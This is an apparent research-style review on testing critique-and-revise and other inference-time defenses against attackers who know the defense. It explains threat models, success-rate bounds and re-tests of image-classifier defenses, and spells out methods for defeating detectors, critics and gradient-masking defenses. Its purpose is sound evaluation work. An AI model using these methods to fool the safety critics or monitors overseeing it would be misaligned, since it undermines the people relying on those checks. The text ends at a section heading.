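# Evaluating inference-time defenses against attackers who know the defense loop

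## What a defense loop is and what an attacker can know about it

An inference-time defense is a safeguard that acts while a language model is answering, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around those refusals, so developers and researchers have added other checks, such as filters on the incoming message or a review of the answer before it goes out. One such review is the critique-and-revise loop, in which the model writes a draft, a critic (often the same model) checks it against a safety rule, and the model rewrites it using the criticism.

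Such loops do well in several published tests. It is harder to test whether they would do as well against an attacker who knows the loop is there and has time to work around it.

### Three draws from a model

A language model has no single answer to a prompt. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software around it usually draws one at random. The notation $p(\cdot \mid \text{prompt})$ stands for that spread of possible texts, and the sign $\sim$ for one draw from it. Gallego (2025), in *MetaSC*, writes the loop as three draws, here with "draft" for Gallego's "response":

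$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{draft} &\sim p(\cdot \mid \text{prompt})\\
\text{critique} &\sim p(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}, \text{draft})\\
\text{revision} &\sim p(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}, \text{draft}, \text{critique})
\end{aligned}
$$

Each line is a separate call to the model, and its input contains the earlier texts and a short fixed instruction. The user normally gets only the revision.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives a harmless example in which the prompt asks for an email requesting a file from a colleague. The draft reads "Send me the data ASAP". The critique is that this is curt and the colleague may take it badly. The revision greets the colleague, Ashley, by name and asks for the data at her earliest convenience. A designer can turn this loop into a defense by changing the standing instructions. Gallego instructs the critic to list specific ways in which the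 draft is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the last call to rewrite the draft without them. Such a loop should leave the email mostly unchanged. Refusing harmless requests like this one, or weakening the answers to them, is called over-refusal.

The loop can repeat, with each revision going back in as a new draft. Madaan and colleagues allowed up to four rounds and kept the history of drafts and comments in the input. The critic can also be a separate model. In *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Gallego (2024) used a model specially trained to judge answers for the critique step and left the other two steps unchanged.

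Two features of the notation matter to an attacker. The prompt stands to the right of the bar in all three lines, so whatever the attacker writes reaches the critic and the rewriting step as well as the drafting step. A designer could show the critic the draft alone, but the critic would then be judging an answer without its question, and the attacker would still have some hold on it through the draft. The other feature is the randomness. What the user receives is one draw from a compound distribution,

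$$
P(\text{revision} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{draft}} \sum_{\text{critique}} p(\text{revision} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{draft}, \text{critique})\; p(\text{critique} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{draft})\; p(\text{draft} \mid \text{prompt}),
$$

so the same attack can fail on one try and succeed on the next. "Does this attack work?" has a probability for an answer.

Some defenses stop after the critique and give the user either the unchanged draft or a fixed refusal, depending on the critic's verdict. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists such detectors among the measures available to anyone deploying a model, but warns that attackers can fool the detector too, and that the detector and the model it monitors may fail together. Blocking withholds the whole answer, but it shows the user no newly generated text. Rewriting can save a mostly fine answer that has one bad paragraph, but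 a model writes the new version with the harmful draft in its input, and nothing checks that version unless the loop runs again.

Researchers used self-critique and revision in training before anyone used it as a defense. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticize and revise its own harmful answers against a short list of written principles, then trained the model on the revisions, so users never interacted with the loop. Madaan and colleagues ran a similar loop at inference time to improve answer quality, without considering attackers.

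Their loop improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but it gained almost nothing on mathematical reasoning because of the critic. When ChatGPT filled that role, its feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. The gains rose above five points when an outside source could tell the model whether its answer was wrong. A defense built this way depends on its critic to find problems, so an attacker has a reason to target the critic.

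### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give its user help it should refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who works against whom: the user against the model's designer in a jailbreak, and an outsider against the user in a prompt injection. Other sources use the terms more loosely. NIST calls the hidden-material case "indirect" prompt injection, because it also recognizes a direct kind that the user types in, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says a jailbreak can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. The difference matters for testing because the two attackers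 get different feedback. A jailbreaker reads every answer and can adjust the next attempt, while someone who has planted text on a web page may never see what the model did with it.

Any statement that a defense "works" needs a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, as well as what the attacker can see and is allowed to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defense is said to withstand small changes to an image, a large change that fools it may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

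Knowledge usually comes in three grades:

- A white-box attacker has the design, the prompts and the weights of every part of the loop, critic included, but not the random draws made at test time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, put the line in the same place for image classifiers: the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness and not its outcome.
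- A gray-box attacker knows the design, and perhaps the prompts, but lacks the weights or some of the intermediate outputs. Someone who has read the paper that describes a loop, and can reach the running system only through a website, is in this position.
- A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

"Gray-box", the middle grade, is used for different levels of access. NIST's example of a gray-box attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses the term for attackers who get the probabilities of individual tokens but not the weights, while Nasr and colleagues call that same access black-box. The labels are even less precise for a defense loop, because an attacker might have the drafting model's weights but know nothing about the critic, or see the final answer but never the critique.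 Describing a test only as "gray-box" therefore leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

The standard assumption in security is that the attacker knows how the system works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Cryptographers keep only the key secret because a leaked key is easy to replace, whereas replacing a leaked design may take years.

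Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by setting two conditions on any secret a defense relies on. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers drawn fresh at answering time meet both conditions because each is used only once. A fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second condition, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

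The random draws inside a critique-and-revise loop can be treated as secret for the same reasons. It is less clear that the critic's standing instruction can be. A designer can change it quickly, but NIST reports work in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Those prompts were given to models that talk to the user directly, and an instruction should be harder to extract from a critic whose comments never leave the system. But an attacker may be able to guess the instruction without extracting it. The critic instructions in Gallego's two papers closely follow the one that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, so an attacker who assumed a similar instruction would often be nearly right.

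An adaptive attack is designed with this knowledge after the defense is fixed. A fixed-set test, by contrast, replays previously collected attacks without adjusting them. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it adaptive to run a well-known attack program with its default settings either, because the program was tuned against older defenses. They ask evaluators to work out why the defense might stop existing attacks, and then to change the attacks accordingly.

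### What a measured success rate bounds

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, on which the attack succeeded. Which of the two makes a large difference. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) writes out a common version, in which a tester has $n$ harmful goals, collects up to $K$ answers for each, and passes every answer to a judge, the model or person that decides outside the defense whether the attack succeeded:

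$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge accepts at least one answer to goal } i\right].
$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the bracket is true and 0 otherwise. This measure counts goals, so retries raise it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% over 90 attempts, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) extends the calculation to 392 attempts, where the same 1% becomes 98%, and objects to comparing a best-of-392 figure with a one-shot figure as though both measured the same thing.

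Now fix a threat model, and let $A$ be the set of all attacks it allows, where "an attack" means a whole procedure with its retries included. Let $s_i(a)$ be the probability, over the loop's random draws, that attack $a$ achieves goal $i$. A defender who wants to know the worst that an allowed attacker could do wants

$$
R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A} s_i(a).
$$

Nobody can compute $R$ by trial, because $A$ contains every prompt and every search strategy within the attacker's budget. A tester runs a small collection $T$ of attacks from $A$ and gets $R_T$, which is $R$ with the maximum taken over $T$ instead of $A$. A maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over all of it, so $R_T \le R$, and the true success rate of the tested attacks is a lower bound on the risk. Suppose the threat model allows three attacks on some goal, with success probabilities of 2%, 5% and 90%.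 Even with exact measurements, a tester who tries only the first two will report 5%, when the risk is 90%.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this argument for image classifiers. In ordinary machine learning, error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of average error, but measured error under attack is lower than the true error by an unknown amount. They called that amount the model's "obscurity" to the attack. A defense can score well because few successful attacks exist or because the tester's method is bad at finding them, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone.

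The inequality concerns true probabilities, which published numbers only estimate. A judge that counts harmless answers as harmful can push the estimate above the real risk, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that picking the best of many answers can amplify those mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on identical model outputs and found that the choice of judge and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. Chance can also inflate an estimate based on a few lucky draws. The lower bound is therefore only as reliable as the judge and the sample behind it. Testers can reduce both kinds of error with checking and repetition, but repeating the same attacks doesn't measure the risk from attacks nobody tried.

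The defender therefore has the heavier burden of proof. Athalye and colleagues write that one working bypass is enough to show that a defense can fail, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed." Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for the same reason, and show how little random testing helps with rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker can search for the failure instead of sampling at random.

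Failed attacks are some evidence that a defense works, and the strength of that evidence depends on the attackers' skill, effort and access. Months of failure by skilled people with white-box access are decent evidence, and they cover weaker attackers too, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Failure by weaker attackers doesn't show that stronger ones would fail. If attacks collected before the defense existed succeed 0% of the time, the true risk could still be anything up to 100%. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

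## Image-classifier defenses re-tested, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested three groups of published image-classifier defenses with attacks built for each defense, and most of the reported robustness disappeared. The 2025 attacks on language-model defenses repeated this pattern.

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is a change of 0.031 to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered each one within that limit.

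A white-box attacker usually looks for such images by following a gradient. Let $L(x,y)$ be a loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly on an image $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the change in the loss for a small change in each pixel. The attack then repeats the step

$$
x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha\cdot\text{normalize}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big),
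$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\text{Proj}$ moves the image back inside the limit. Without an informative gradient the search goes nowhere, even when adversarial examples exist.

### 2017: ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. A detector rejects images that look tampered with, much as the critic in a defense loop rejects harmful drafts. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows its type but not its trained weights, and one who knows everything about it.

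Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about the defense, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of weak attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of untouched images.

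For the fully informed attacker they rewrote the loss to cover the detector too. Suppose the classifier gives each of $N$ classes a score $Z_F(x)_i$, and a second network gives a score $Z_D(x)$ that is positive when it suspects tampering. They combined the two into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial":

$$
G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1.\end{cases}
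$$

When the detector flags an input, the extra class gets the top score. An attacker who gets $G$ to choose a wrong class among the first $N$ therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such detector had caught 98% of the attacks designed to fool only the classifier. The combined attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

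The detector that held up best used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It ran each image 30 times and rejected those on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial images. The variance term in the attack's loss depended on probabilities, which can differ by orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance it against the rest of the loss. They dropped that term and averaged the ordinary loss over many fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so stopping after the first one would have made the detector look much better than it was. The changes it needed were large enough that people could begin to notice them on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they were about five times larger than usual but still invisible. Carlini and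 Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

Another detector, which looked for unusual statistical patterns, relied on a quirk of MNIST. The border pixels of a normal digit are almost always zero, and standard attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank borders, the difference between normal and attacked images disappeared.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, later gave a reason to distrust strong detector results before attacking them. A detector that either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within distance $\epsilon$ of the original can be turned into a classifier that is robust within $\epsilon/2$. Given an altered image at distance $\epsilon/2$, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's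 label. The search always finds one because the original is in range. Any accepted image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, so its label is correct. The search is far too slow to use, but the argument provides a sanity check on detector results. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published results implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

### 2018: obfuscated gradients

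Athalye and colleagues selected the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. They excluded two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box security. One of the remaining nine was a detection measure that its designers hadn't meant as a defense.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design deprives an attacker of a useful gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. They also described three ways a gradient can fail to be useful and how an attacker can overcome each.

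Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because some step of the defense has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Many defenses clean the image with a preprocessor $g$ and classify the result, so that the output is $f(g(x))$. If $g$ rounds or compresses, its derivative is zero or undefined. The remedy is to run the real defense forwards, but to put a differentiable stand-in for $g$ on the backward pass, where the attacker calculates the gradient. When $g(x)\approx x$, the identity function will often do, and its derivative is 1:

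$$
\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.
$$

In an invented example, an image has a single pixel of brightness 0.34, and a preprocessor rounds it to the nearest tenth, so the classifier receives 0.3. The classifier's loss is $L(u)=u^2$ for an input $u$, and it gives the wrong label once $u$ reaches 0.4. Small changes to the pixel still round to 0.3, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary attack leaves the pixel unchanged. The stand-in gives $L'(0.3)=0.6$, which is the wrong derivative but has the right sign for the attack, so the attacker brightens the pixel. A step of 0.02, well inside the limit of 0.031, takes the pixel to 0.36, which the real preprocessor rounds to 0.4, and the classifier fails.

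Athalye and colleagues used this method against image compression and reduced colour depth, two of five transformations proposed in one paper. The paper's strongest transformations, which had kept accuracy above 60%, were also random, so the attack on them combined the stand-in with averaging and reduced accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues also attacked a defense that recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, replacing its hard steps with smooth ramps. Combined with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, that defense had a reported accuracy of 80%. The attack reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved alone.

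Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the image or the network. One draw of the randomness gives a misleading gradient, so the attacker averages over many. With $t$ a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$,

$$
\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).
$$

One defense resized and padded each image at random. It kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

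Gradients vanish or explode when a defense feeds the output of one computation into the next many times, because the attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all the stages. If each derivative is around 0.1, their product over ten stages is about $10^{-10}$. The attacker can avoid this through reparameterization, which means searching over a different variable $z$ and setting $x=h(z)$. The function $h$ is differentiable, and the defense $g$ leaves its outputs unchanged, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$. Then $f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z))$, and the gradient no longer passes through $g$.

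Defense-GAN, the partly broken defense, shows how this works and where it can fail. It replaces each image with the closest one that a trained image generator $G$ can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own outputs by solving

$$
\min_z\ \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z)),
$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes the desired mistake and $c$ sets its weight. They found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defense would pass through unchanged. But the real version only approximates the closest image, and its errors shifted these examples enough to spoil them. With a stand-in on the backward pass they succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST.

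A critique-and-revise loop has all three features that make gradient attacks unreliable: it passes discrete words from one model call to the next, draws them at random, and chains several calls together. A failed gradient attack on such a loop may therefore be weak evidence that the loop is safe. Averaging is the easiest remedy to carry over, since a tester can repeat the same prompt many times. The identity stand-in has no obvious equivalent for a model that rewrites an answer.

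### When an attack fails for technical reasons

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defense is spoiling gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the alteration falls short of 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the whole image.
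- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The pixel-recoding defense had shown one of these signs in its designers' own results. Black-box attacks cut its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attack can be less effective than a black-box attack if it depends on a bad gradient.

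Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, re-tested nine defenses without access to their weights. The adaptive attacker queried each defense for labels, trained a substitute model on them, and attacked the substitute. Seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over no defense.

The five signs soon became a checklist, and designers of randomized defenses would report seeing none of them and conclude that their gradients were sound. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. The counterexample was a defense that adds trainable noise inside the network and had passed all five checks in its original paper. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,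 a model with adversarial training but no noise kept 50.9% accuracy under a standard iterative attack. Adding the noise raised that to 60.6%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws, the noisy model's accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than that of the model without noise.

If a tester sees one of these signs, the attack needs repair, but seeing none doesn't establish that the attack is good. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into six automatic measurements, with a suggested repair for each, and gave the same warning about a clean result. One measurement catches attacks that find an adversarial example partway through, carry on, and return a later image that no longer works. They found this programming fault in the standard iterative attack as implemented in the four most-used Python attack libraries. Attacks can also run into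 trouble on undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in such classifiers, trained on voting data, to the limits of computer arithmetic.

### 2020: thirteen defenses, mostly with adaptive tests

By 2020 designers had taken much of this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the share of new defenses with an adaptive evaluation at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They asked whether those evaluations were any good. (Their notes on the thirteen defenses record three with no explicit adaptive analysis, so "nearly all" is a little generous.)

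"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) re-tested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. The paper chose each defense to illustrate a different idea and skipped any expected to fail in the same way as another. It reported every defense initially selected. All thirteen did worse than claimed. The designers of twelve replied when contacted and confirmed the results.

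For seven of the defenses, the CIFAR-10 accuracies are easy to compare:

| Defense | Original evaluation | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers that keep only their largest outputs, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| New training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree (limit 0.01) | 48% | 0% |
| Mixing each input with other images | about 57% | 44% |
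| Random masking and reconstruction (ME-Net), with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |

The perturbation limit was about 0.031 unless the table gives another. The image-mixing defense used a model that already had 42.5% accuracy under attack. Its apparent gain of almost 15 points over that model shrank to about one when re-tested. ME-Net ended up less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone, which reaches 40% or more.

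Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They blamed the failures of the original evaluations on method, especially on designers who reused an adaptive attack from an older defense without changing it for the new one. Their own attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. One detector accepted an image only if random noise barely affected the classifier's output and a short attack could change the image's label. Its designers had tested it with an attack whose loss combined four terms, which can easily conflict. Tramèr and colleagues made one altered image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the altered images. When a simple attack fails, the cause is also easier to find because fewer parts could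 be at fault.

Tramèr and colleagues also advised attacking the whole defense wherever possible. One defense compressed images, and its designers tested it with adversarial examples made against the bare classifier. Compression removed the examples' effect, but this test resembles replaying old jailbreaks against a new loop. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in their attack, they had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, compared with about 15 when it had no defense.

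An attack on a complicated defense can work better if it targets the component that matters most. One classifier combined three networks, four scoring terms and a detector. Only one of the four terms varied much between classes, and an attack on that term cut the classifier's accuracy below 5%. In the error-correcting ensemble, a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients unstable, and removing it accounted for most of the attack's success. The designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same flat grey. They took the downward slope of their accuracy curve as evidence that the gradients were not spoiled, but accuracy that high at that limit showed that their attack was failing.

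The most general of these lessons is that a loss can be easy to optimize and still be a poor measure of success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The designers of the adversarially trained detectors in the table had tested them carefully against adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected them to hold. In one version, a classifier chose a label, and then the detector for that label accepted or rejected the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of the highest-scoring wrong-class detector, even if the defense would use a different detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed a wrong label in advance, pushed the classifier to that label, and then raised the score of that label's detector. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result, which reduced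 accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Someone testing a critique-and-revise loop could make the same mistake by choosing prompts according to how harmful the first draft is. An attack fails if the revision is harmless, however harmful the draft was, so the score that guides the search should come from the final answer.

Two more of their themes concern the search for adversarial examples. The first is to try different search methods and run them for long enough. Tripling the step size alone cut the accuracy of the ensemble trained to disagree by 22 points, and adding more steps and restarts removed most of what remained. The second is to use a strong attack in adversarial training, since a model trained on weak attacks won't resist better ones. They applied their themes flexibly. Against one ensemble, they knowingly used an inconsistent loss, and it still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

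ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, was originally tested with an adaptive attack that was too weak. Its designers used the identity function as a stand-in on the backward pass, as the 2018 work suggested, and measured 35% accuracy for the version without adversarial training. They hadn't averaged over the random deletions, and averaging over 40 of them lowered accuracy to 15%. The reconstruction also turned out not to be close to the original image, so the assumption behind the stand-in was doubtful. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense. Later work on automated attacks tests this view.

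### What held up, and what the selection hides

Adversarial training survived the 2018 re-test. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to do well on the worst alteration within the limit $\epsilon$:

$$
\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].
$$

The inner maximum is taken over alterations $\delta$ that change no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. Training approximates it by running an iterative attack on each batch of images. Athalye and colleagues' attacks reduced the original version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47% at the usual limit, which did not refute its designers' claims. A related method fell to 15% at half that limit, which also matched its designers' claims. Both groups had tested their own models with strong iterative attacks and reported modest accuracy.

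Even so, at 47% the attacker succeeds more than half the time. The protection also depends on the kind of alteration used in training, and the method was hard to scale to ImageNet in 2018. Tramèr's 2021 paper still called it the only defense without a proof to have "stood the test of time". Some variants may be weaker than they look. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes later work that found masked gradients in one popular version at certain settings. The wider problem is also unsolved. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered images using public models and an attack technique proposed in 2016, then showed them to commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attempts to make the systems misidentify people and to evade content filters succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

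Some other ideas still had some value. ME-Net's classifier, tested without its preprocessing, never fell below 10% accuracy, which is unusual for a network with no adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues said they were judging the evaluations and were not claiming that the underlying techniques were worthless. These attack methods also do not defeat every defense. When *Keep It Real* (2025) applied them to preprocessors that compress and rebuild an image, accuracy collapsed with one preprocessor but fell only slightly with two that produced highly realistic images.

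None of the three studies drew a random sample of published defenses or of those in use, so results such as ten out of ten and thirteen out of thirteen don't estimate how often defenses fail. The 2017 study covered the earliest detector papers, the 2018 study covered defenses from one conference that claimed white-box robustness without proof, and the 2020 study covered defenses chosen for variety and interest. The studies also aren't fully independent, since Nicholas Carlini was an author of all three. Still, a successful attack on a particular defense is valid however that defense was chosen, and the code is public for others to check. The best-supported finding is that competent designers, some of whom had tried to attack their own defenses adaptively, overestimated the robustness of those defenses by tens of percentage points. A 2022 re-test found similar problems in defenses that do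 extra computation on each input, which makes them more like a critique-and-revise loop.

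## Defenses that optimize at test time, re-tested in 2022

The closest precedent for critique-and-revise loops is a group of image defenses that run a small optimization on each image before classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. All nine did worse than reported, and none significantly improved on an ordinary classifier with good adversarial training.

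### What the nine defenses do

Seven of the defenses clean the input by adjusting the image until it scores well on some secondary measure, then pass it to the unchanged classifier. The other two adapt the model by altering what passes between the classifier's layers. The literature calls both kinds "adaptive" because the computation adjusts to each image. This use of the word is unrelated to adaptive attacks.

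Croce and colleagues identified four building blocks of these defenses. All nine defenses use an iterative algorithm, though one takes only a single step. Seven use a helper network, such as a detector trained to tell altered images from clean ones. Three use randomness, and one uses outside data by comparing the input with other images.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and running time relative to the static model, which is the same classifier without the extra test-time steps.

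| Defense | Blocks besides iteration | Reported | Re-test | Static model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that settles into a stable state | helper | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raising the loss for all classes at once | randomness | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Lowering a detector's suspicion | helper | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restoring natural image structure | helper, randomness, outside data | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
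| Raising confidence in the current label | none | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Correcting each layer's output (limit 2/255) | helper | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Making two altered copies agree | helper | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One-step repair guided by a detector | helper | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removing noise with a generative model | helper, randomness | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

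The 34.5% is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction. The designers had claimed 50%, and had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible.

The defenses in the top four rows each weakened a classifier that was already robust. Three of these drops in accuracy are two points or less, and I would not draw conclusions from any one of them alone, because accuracy hardly changed when Croce and colleagues applied the loss-raising defense to two other classifiers.

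Only the detector-guided defense lost much accuracy, 5.5 points here and about five on the harder CIFAR-100. It is safer to conclude that the extra computation did not help when the classifier was already robust. When the classifier was not robust, the noise-removing defense raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%, but it took 176 times as much computation, and accuracy stayed well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

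The confidence-raising defense had little chance of helping, because it moves the image toward whatever label the classifier already prefers. The label stays the same, and only the confidence scores become less useful to an attacker. An attack that used only labels, with a budget of 10,000 queries, left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defense.

### Two of the re-tests

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020) started from the idea that a classifier should treat two altered copies of a clean image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$, in the same way. Their defense looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the image that minimizes the disagreement

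$$
\lVert f(a_1(x+\delta)) - f(a_2(x+\delta)) \rVert_2 ,
$$

where $f$ is the classifier. The search takes five gradient steps, repeats them for eleven limits on the size of $\delta$, and keeps the result with the least disagreement. With two copies per step, that makes 110 forward and backward passes before the classification itself.

The reported 51.02% came from a one-step attack on the static model, whose altered images the designers then ran through the defense. In their tests the one-step attack often beat an iterative one, a known sign of a failing attack. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defense instead. The usual identity stand-in would take the gradient only at the final, cleaned image. They averaged it over the successive versions $z_1,\dots,z_T$ that the cleaning produces:

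$$
g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{z_t} L(z_t, y).
$$

This pushes every version toward a wrong label, including the last. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) added a layer that behaves like a physical system coming to rest, so that small disturbances to the image should die away. They reported that adding it to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. Part of their evidence came from testing the defense on images altered to fool the static model, which lacks the layer. They made these images with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks that returns the original image when it fails. AutoAttack failed against the static model on more than half the images, so most of the images in this test were unaltered.

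Croce and colleagues repeated that test and measured 60.9% accuracy. They then used an attack program that returns the most damaging image it has found, even if the static model still classifies it correctly. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the static model's 53.9%. A default setting in the attack software had therefore accounted for nearly nine points of the apparent robustness.

### Later re-tests of purification

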